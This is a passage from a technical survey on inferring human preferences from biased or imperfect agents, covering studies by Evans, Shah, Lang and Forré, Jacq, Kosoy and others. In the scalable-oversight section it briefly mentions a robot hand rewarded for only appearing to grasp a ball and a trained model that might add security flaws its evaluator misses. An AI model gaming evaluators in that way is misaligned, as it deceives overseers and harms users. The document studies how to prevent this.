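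Suppose someone is walking to a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. A doughnut gives her a utility of 6 when she eats it and −4 one step later. A meal at the café gives her 5 one step after she arrives. Without discounting, the café is worth 5 and the doughnut 2. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, a doughnut three steps away is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7, and the café, four steps away, is worth 5/6 ≈ 0.83, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, one step further on, is worth only 5/3, so she goes into the shop.

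Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this. A sophisticated agent knows that she would give in. If a longer route avoids the shop and reaches the café in five steps, she takes it, because it is worth 5/7, or about 0.71, slightly more than the doughnut. An observer who knew nothing about temptation would find both walks puzzling, because the naive agent doesn't take the best path to any destination and the sophisticated one seems to prefer a longer walk.

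Evans and colleagues infer preferences by giving each combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise a prior probability, multiplying it by the probability that such an agent would take the observed path, and rescaling the results. In one test, an agent goes to a doughnut shop on two trips and takes the long route to the café on a third. Their program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version that does not model temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

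They also asked people to judge the same behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café, with a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. An even split would still be far from everyone choosing the place the agent visited most. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the agent go straight to the café twice, then gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who saw a single walk with no background information, more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, the agent might not have known that a closer doughnut shop was open, or might have gone out of her way for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

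These experiments show that the program's inferences roughly match people's. They can't show that either set of inferences is right, because the walker is only a line on a map and has no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

Their method works if the agent's real planner is on the list and the prior probabilities are sensible. The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior, since it rises when they give high levels of noise a lower prior probability. If the real mistake isn't on the list, the program has to attribute the behaviour to something that is. For example, the list doesn't include the sunk-cost effect, so if Mira stays to the end of a dull film because she has paid for the ticket, the program would have to explain her staying by taste, noise or a false belief about the ending.

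When the biases an observer considers include the agent's actual bias, that bias can even make her preferences easier to infer. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what two nearby rewards are worth. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer can tell from her path which one she prefers.

### Learning the planner from data

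A wrong guess about somebody's bias can be worse than no guess. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

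Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of guessing it. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When the network imitates an agent well, the observer can infer the agent's rewards on a new map by adjusting the reward function until the network's policy matches what the agent does there.

They assume throughout that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to exclude the reversed explanation, because an agent who minimises −R in every task behaves like one who maximises R. So they add one of two assumptions. The first is that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some tasks, and can train the network on those. The second is that the agent is close to optimal. In that case, the observer trains the network to imitate a perfect agent in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards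 together to fit the real agent.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated agent in random mazes. The agents included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and both kinds of hyperbolic discounter, each with and without Boltzmann noise. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the reward function it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned.

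| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, assuming the agent is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% |
| Exact calculation for a perfect agent | 71.9% |
| Network that imitates a perfect agent | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The version with neither further assumption earned almost no reward, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, it predicted 72.4% of a perfect agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed near-optimality. An observer who judged these methods by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned least about what the agent wanted. The ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is therefore a practical problem as well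 as a logical one.

Shah and colleagues are disappointed with the learned planners, because a network is a poor substitute for an exact calculation. When the agent was perfect, exact calculation earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned less than 90%. Exact calculation also did well with biased agents whose choices weren't noisy, earning between 87.5% and 98.9%. But it earned only 8.7% with an agent whose only bias was Boltzmann noise, which is why its average is so low. It loses its advantage when the observer is wrong about the noise, which matters because real people's choices are noisy.

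These agents also had the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues think real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Suppose the observer learns Mira's planner from card games, where he knows she wants to win. He may learn how far ahead she looks and how often she gets distracted, but not that she thinks kulfi is a pickle, because kulfi never comes up in the games. He will then infer from her lunches that she doesn't like it.

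An observer can also assume that mistakes fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well, assuming either that its average shortfall shrinks to zero or that its policy approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for several inference methods in these settings and shows where no guarantee is possible. Mira fits neither description before August, because she gets no news about her coupons and so has nothing to learn from.

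### When the observer knows what the agent believes

Developers often train AI systems on scores from human evaluators, who can be wrong about what they are scoring. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes gave it good scores when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling what the evaluator believes. An observer who knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball can treat her good score as approval of grasping.

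They describe each piece of behaviour by its features. Write λ for the features it really has, ε for the features that the evaluator believes it has, and R for the value she places on each feature. Then

- her score is Σ ε(ω) · R(ω), summed over all features ω
- the real value to her is Σ λ(ω) · R(ω).

The observer knows λ, ε and the scores, and has to find R. One of their examples is an evaluator who reviews computer code. Suppose she gives 2 points to a valid program with a security flaw that she misses. The observer should conclude only that validity is worth 2 to her. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores fit every possible value for flaws, including a positive one, and a machine trained on the result might add flaws on purpose. Now suppose she also gives −3 to a valid program in which she notices a flaw. Since validity is worth 2, a flaw must be worth −5 to her. The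 first program is therefore also worth −3 to her, although she scored it at 2, and the observer has corrected her mistake without showing it to her.

Lang and Forré prove that an observer can recover a person's real values if he can write the true features of every possible piece of behaviour as a weighted sum of the features she believes she sees. This can work even if she misjudges many programs, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of problem.

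The key assumption is that the observer knows what Mira believes. If he wrongly thinks that misinformed Mira gives her coupons an even chance of working, he will conclude from her refusals that she likes an ice cream no more than the cash.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can list all of an evaluator's concepts and beliefs. They prove that the observer can use a richer model instead, if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows and the scores still leave no ambiguity. They propose building one from a large AI model, whose internal activity would supply the features. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator. It could be an earlier, less capable version from the same training run, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. The observer would learn which of the second version's features predict the evaluator's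 scores, then apply the same values to the features that the original model detects.

They haven't tested this, and they call the part about imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative. An AI model told to think like the evaluator may give her answers while its internal activity still represents the flaw she missed. The observer would then match her 2 points to a program with a visible flaw and infer that she doesn't mind flaws.

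## Inferring one utility function from agents of different capability

When misinformed Mira learns that her coupons are good, she switches from taking the cash to taking the coupon. If an observer has already inferred a utility function from her earlier choices, her score on it falls. An observer who hasn't settled on one yet can use the switch as evidence. Mira now knows more, so her new choice is probably better by her own standards. He can therefore infer that an ice cream is probably worth more to her than the cash, even if he doesn't know what she used to believe.

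The same reasoning rules out most of the explanations that fitted Mira's policy when she always took the cash. Under the greedy and reversed explanations, the switch makes her worse off, and under the indifferent one it makes no difference. Only the reasonable and anti-greedy explanations imply that she has improved, and both rank the coupon above the cash. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, because the observer has also assumed that the later Mira is more capable. If he orders the two policies wrongly, he will infer the opposite preference.

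Capability depends on the utility function the observer is trying to find, so he has to order the policies by something else, such as amount of practice, chess rating or computing power. Even how much true information an agent has can be a poor guide to its capability. Suppose the canteen's ice cream contains nuts, and Mira has an allergy she doesn't know about. She takes the cash at first, switches to the coupons when she learns that they are good, and goes back to the cash when she learns about the allergy. Both of the beliefs she gained were true, but the first made her worse off.

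### A test for a whole sequence

An observer can check whether any utility function rises at every step of such a sequence. Write d₀, d₁, …, dₙ for the outcome probabilities that the successive policies produce. He needs utilities u such that

Σ u(o) · [d_k(o) − d_{k−1}(o)] > 0 for every step k, summed over all outcomes o.

Such a function exists exactly when no weighted average of the changes d_k − d_{k−1} is zero. (The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.)

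If a weighted average of the changes is zero, the same weighted average of the rises in expected utility is also zero, so the rises can't all be positive. Conversely, if no weighted average of the changes is zero, there is one, v, that is closest to zero, and the observer can use its entries as his utilities. If expected utility then failed to rise at some step, moving slightly from v towards that step's change would give a weighted average even closer to zero, which is impossible because v is the closest.

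Mira's sequence of cash, coupon, cash fails the test because the two changes are exact opposites, so their average is zero. It should fail, because her true utility fell at the first step. With only two outcomes, any reversal fails, even a partial one. With three outcomes, a sequence can fail even if no outcome's probability returns to where it was after a simple swap. The table shows how often a colleague chose each of three things in four successive weeks.

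| Week | Ice cream | Cake | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% | 30% |

She moves from cake to cash, then to ice cream, then back to cake. With weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the three changes cancel. If she improved every week, cash would have to be better than cake, ice cream better than cash, and cake better than ice cream.

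The test is hard to pass when there are few outcomes and many steps. Ten changes in independent random directions would pass about 2% of the time with three outcomes, half the time with six, and practically always with eleven. Real behaviour usually involves far more outcomes than observed steps, so the observer can nearly always find a function that rises at every step, and usually a great many.

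A sequence can also pass the test and give the wrong answer. While Mira still believes the rumour about the coupons, she takes one 35% of the time at β = 2. If she becomes less distracted and her β rises to 10, she takes one only 5% of the time. The observer sees Mira choosing cash more often as she becomes more careful and concludes that she prefers it. If she later learns the truth and takes the coupon 98% of the time, the sequence reverses and fails the test, so he can see that there is a problem, but he gets no such sign if everyone he watches believes the rumour at every level of care.

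Some errors require skill. Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler thought tails was due after three heads. A beginner who ignores earlier tosses might take the better bet, while someone with more practice might notice the run and take the worse one. An observer who assumes that practice improves choices will infer that the more practised gambler enjoys winning on tails after a run of heads.

### Watching an agent learn

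In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring a reward function from an agent that is still improving. In their example, Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob, who doesn't speak their language, watches her improve and tries to work out the game well enough to beat them both. Her early mistakes may help him, because when she corrects them he learns what to avoid.

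They call one policy an improvement on another if its value is higher on the true reward function. To infer that function, they also assume a particular way of improving. The learner works out the value of each action on the assumption that she will go back to her old policy π₁ afterwards. Her new policy π₂ then follows the Boltzmann model with those values. Write α for 1/β, and D for a measure of how much the two policies differ in a given state. The observer can then calculate a reward function

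r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ · (average of D over the next states).

The inferred reward function may differ from the learner's true one, but it has the same optimal policy. The observer needs to know both policies, the transition probabilities, γ and α.

At Mira's counter, either choice leads to the same next lunch, so the D term cancels. If her new policy is to take the coupon 69% of the time and α is 0.5, the coupon is worth 0.5 × ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.4 more than the cash. Her old policy doesn't affect this calculation, but it does matter in longer tasks, where the value of walking to the parlour, for instance, depends on whether she used to stay there. The 0.4 is correct only because the new Mira values the coupon correctly. If she had changed her policy while still believing the rumour, and now took the coupon 35% of the time, the same formula would give the coupon a value 0.3 below the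 cash's.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world. The learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 after one improvement. From those two policies, the observer inferred a reward function whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. They then gave the observer only samples of behaviour and varied how the learner improved. When it improved by random amounts, the learner's best policy averaged 1.76 and the observer's averaged 3.95. When it used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that doesn't improve in the way the formula assumes, the learner averaged 3.99 and the observer 3.65, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

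They also tested four simulated robots, scoring the observer on a scale where 0 is the learner's score at the start of the observation and 1 is its score at the end. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 with three of the robots. With the fourth, Hopper, it scored −0.99, far below the learner's starting point. Jacq and colleagues suggest that Hopper often fell over early in training and stayed down, and that the observer's program inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. If so, the program mistook a beginner's repeated error for a preference, even though its designers built it to learn from improvement.

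Later work relaxes some requirements and adds others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer the learner's policy parameters after each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only the learner's states and actions, but assumes that she improves by gradient steps of a known, small size. In both cases, she updates her policy to increase the true reward.

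Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume less about how the agent learns. One of their models requires only that her average shortfall shrinks to zero. For a single repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can predict that her latest action is the best one. If he acted on these predictions, his total loss would exceed hers by at most 1. But he can't generally learn how much better one option is than another. Someone who takes the coupon every day from the start has no shortfall whether she loves ice cream or is indifferent between the two options.

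The other model gives the observer more information. The agent follows the Boltzmann model using estimated rewards, which approach the true rewards quickly enough that her total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. The observer counts how often she has taken each action and calculates the rewards that would produce those frequencies. His average error shrinks too, as long as she keeps taking every action often enough.

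The error can shrink slowly. If Mira makes 100 choices while she believes the rumour and 100 after she learns the truth, she takes the coupon 52% of the time overall, and the observer puts the gap between coupon and cash at 0.04 instead of 0.4. After 900 informed choices he puts it at 0.32. He weights all her choices equally, so he ignores her improvement. If she never learns the truth, the guarantee doesn't apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture people's limited rationality, because a perfect Boltzmann agent would need exact estimates of every reward.

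### Several imperfect agents

An observer may also watch several people, assume that they want the same thing, and give each a separate β. This works well if they differ only in how distracted they are, since changing β does not change the ranking of the options.

A false belief breaks the method. Suppose misinformed Mira takes the coupon 35% of the time, while a colleague with the same tastes who knows the coupons are good takes it 69% of the time. Because β can't be negative, no shared utilities can put one rate below half and the other above it. If he pools equal numbers of their choices, the best fit ranks ice cream first and gives Mira a β of zero, which means she chooses at random. This worsens the fit by 0.043 nats for each of her choices, while treating the colleague as random would worsen it by 0.074 nats for each of his. So if the record contains more than about 1.7 misinformed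 choices for every informed one, the best fit instead ranks cash first and treats the informed colleague as random.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* avoids modelling how people make errors. For each person k, the observer declares a number ε_k, an upper limit on how far her policy falls short of the best one on the true reward function. He then keeps every reward function R that satisfies

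(value of the best policy on R) − (value of person k's policy on R) ≤ ε_k for every k.

This limit covers systematic errors as well as random ones. On Mira's true utilities, her misinformed policy falls short by 0.26 and her informed policy by 0.12. The scale is fixed by requiring the two values to be non-negative and add up to 1.6, as the true values of 1 and 0.6 do. If the observer declares the exact shortfalls, he can infer from the misinformed policy alone that an ice cream is worth between 0.44 and 1. Adding the informed policy narrows this to between 0.71 and 1. The range still includes the true value of 1, despite Mira's mistake.

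The set of possible rewards can only shrink as the observer adds people. The paper proves that this set comes close to the right one if some mixture of the people's behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small. It also gives a guarantee when everybody is far from optimal, provided that the limits are nearly exact and that each badly wrong reward function is ruled out by somebody's behaviour. The people don't have to be ranked from worst to best, which is useful when each is good at a different part of the task. In some cases, using a separate β for each person leaves a fixed amount of error even though the set of possible rewards comes arbitrarily close to the right one.

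All of this assumes that the declared limits don't exclude any correct reward function. If the observer thinks misinformed Mira is nearly optimal and declares a limit of 0.1, he will conclude that an ice cream is worth between 0.66 and 0.88, which excludes the true value. A second person who believes the rumour will give him the same range, so he won't notice a contradiction. He could avoid this error by declaring a very large limit, but then he would exclude nothing. To choose the right limit, he has to know how much reward Mira loses through her mistakes, which depends on what she wants.

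### Attention and planning time

A person can also pay more attention to some of her preferences than to others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe somebody who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances, although she would like the robot to stay well away from it. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β:

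probability of a demonstration ∝ exp(Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i), summed over all features i,

where φ_i is the total amount of feature i in the demonstration and θ_i is how much she cares about it. Demonstrations provide information only about the product β_i · θ_i. If it is close to zero, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been thinking about the cup.

Their program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones are unclear, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with those in mind. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, targeted requests recovered people's reward functions significantly better than random requests. But the program treats low variation as a sign that the person paid attention, so it would miss a consistent mistake. Mira refuses kulfi every time, so a robot using this method to learn from her lunches would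 not ask her about it.

Changing β makes a person's choices more or less random, but it doesn't explain why some good options are harder to find than others. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) modelled this directly in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* by assuming that all the agents have the same reward function but stop planning after different amounts of computation. Their program infers the shared rewards together with each agent's usual computation budget. It uses planning procedures that can stop at any point and still return an answer, so one long run also provides the answers for all the shorter budgets.

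By comparing agents who plan differently, an observer can infer preferences that no single agent would reveal. Suppose two of Mira's colleagues are at the office, where staying is worth 1 an hour to both of them, and the observer wants to know x, the hourly value of staying at the parlour. One colleague looks two steps ahead and stays, while the other looks three steps ahead and walks to the parlour. With γ at 0.9, the first compares 1.9 for staying with 0.9x for walking, and the second compares 2.71 with 1.71x. The observer can conclude that x is between 1.58 and 2.11. If he assumed that both were perfect planners, he could explain their choices only by supposing that x was 1.11 and that both were indifferent between staying and walking.

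Jacob and colleagues tested the method in mazes with five exits, using simulated agents with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their program recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They acknowledge that these conditions were ideal, because the agents planned exactly as the program assumed. In a game where people described colours to each other, the budgets did not clearly improve accuracy, but they separated skilled pairs of players from unskilled ones more clearly than a Boltzmann parameter did.

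With real chess games, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. Predictions were only slightly more accurate, matching 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an earlier method and 42.1% for a network that didn't search ahead. The researchers first trained a network on about six million moves from human games to estimate the value of positions, then inferred the budgets, instead of inferring values and budgets together. If players at every level overrate a certain kind of position, the network may too, and giving a simulated player a larger budget won't necessarily correct the error. The maze agents had no such shared misjudgements and were limited only in how far they searched.

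### Inferring intelligence and goals together

The observer might not have to assume in advance how an agent falls short. Vanessa Kosoy's penalty for complexity is part of a measure of how intelligently a policy pursues a goal. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

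for every policy π′ whose expected utility, calculated with those beliefs, is at least as high as that of π. Here C measures complexity, counting both the length of a description and the time and memory needed to use it. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point that favours simple environments.

The aim of chess takes little space to write down, but any program that wins as often as a grandmaster is complicated or needs a lot of computation. If the aim and the beliefs together have a complexity of 1,000 and every such program has a complexity of at least 10,000, the formula gives the grandmaster's policy a score of at least 9,000. Shah's twitching robot scores about zero, since a policy of twitching is as simple as the goal of twitching. A utility function built to fit a policy also gives a score of about zero, because it is as complicated as the policy.

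Kosoy hopes that an observer could watch a policy that is optimal for a limited amount of computation and use this approach to produce one that is optimal for more. This would solve the problem of changing an agent's intelligence while keeping its goal. She conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough, all the explanations that give it a high score lead to nearly equally good behaviour. She later came to think her formal version was false, though another version might be true.

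Kosoy's earlier work gives an example in which one agent thinks more on some occasions than on others. A patient wants whichever pill works, but starts out 90% confident in homeopathy. He then sees a controlled experiment that favours conventional medicine. If he has no time to think, he doesn't realise that the experiment bears on his choice, and he takes the homeopathic pill. If he has time, he makes the connection and takes the conventional one. Even if he is usually in a hurry, an observer who models his beliefs correctly should infer that he would prefer the conventional pill. Kosoy concedes that an observer who infers the beliefs and the utility function together could fit both to accidents of the patient's behaviour. The example also wouldn't work for a patient who became more attached to homeopathy the longer he thought.

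*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses the related question of whether to describe a system as pursuing a goal at all. It describes a device by listing its output for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is one or the other, based only on its behaviour. The paper's example is an object moving around a small grid. Unlike Kosoy's measure, which gives a degree of intelligence, this one gives an observer's probability that the system is an agent. For Mira, an observer could compare "always takes the cash" with "maximises cash", but neither description includes ice cream. The observer would still have to add agents with false beliefs to the list of candidates.

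*Finding Goals in the World Model*, an online proposal from 2022, applies a related measure from Kosoy's later work to the design of AI systems. The system would build a model of the world, find a particular person's policy in it, infer her utility function and then search for actions that serve it. Each candidate function U would get a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (probability that a random policy does at least as well on U as she does),

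where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. Her measured intelligence on U is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability in the denominator. The proposal predicts that the inferred function will stay close to what she wants even if she is irrational in many ways. Adding her mistakes to the function would make it longer, so it should be better to keep the function simple and give her a lower intelligence.

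Whether this works depends on how regular the mistakes are. Suppose Mira makes 20 equally important choices between two desserts and gets 19 right. A random policy that tosses a coin for each choice has a 21 in 2²⁰ chance of doing at least as well, so her measured intelligence is 15.6 bits. A function that includes her one mistake as a preference would raise this to 20 bits, a gain of 4.4. But specifying which choice is the exception takes 4.3 bits, and specifying that there is an exception takes a little more, so the simple function should score slightly higher overall.

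Now suppose five of the choices involve kulfi and she gets all five wrong because she thinks it is a pickle. Her measured intelligence on her true utility function is only 5.6 bits. A function that gives kulfi a low value raises it to 20 bits, a gain of 14.4. If adding "kulfi is bad" to the function takes 8 bits, the mistaken function still comes out 6.4 bits ahead, which is odds of about 85 to 1 in its favour. A short rule can describe a systematic error, so the complexity penalty gives little protection against the errors that cause the most trouble.

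According to the proposal, intelligence and simplicity will probably need different weights, which could be set by testing the method on simpler agents. Giving intelligence less weight would make it harder to add the rule about kulfi, but also harder to add a real dislike of kulfi. The proposal also allows for the possibility that people have very low intelligence on any utility function they would endorse, although it describes this as less likely than the alternative.

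Evidence from a second agent can correct the mistake. A colleague with the same tastes knows what kulfi is and gets all 20 choices right. On the true function, her intelligence is 20 bits and Mira's is 5.6, and on the mistaken function the numbers are swapped. The totals are equal, so the true function is favoured by the 8 bits it saves by leaving out the rule, or 256 to 1. The observer doesn't need to know which of the two is more capable, so he would get the same answer if only experts made the mistake. But if the colleague also thinks that kulfi is a pickle, the mistaken function is favoured by about 21 bits, or nearly two million to one.
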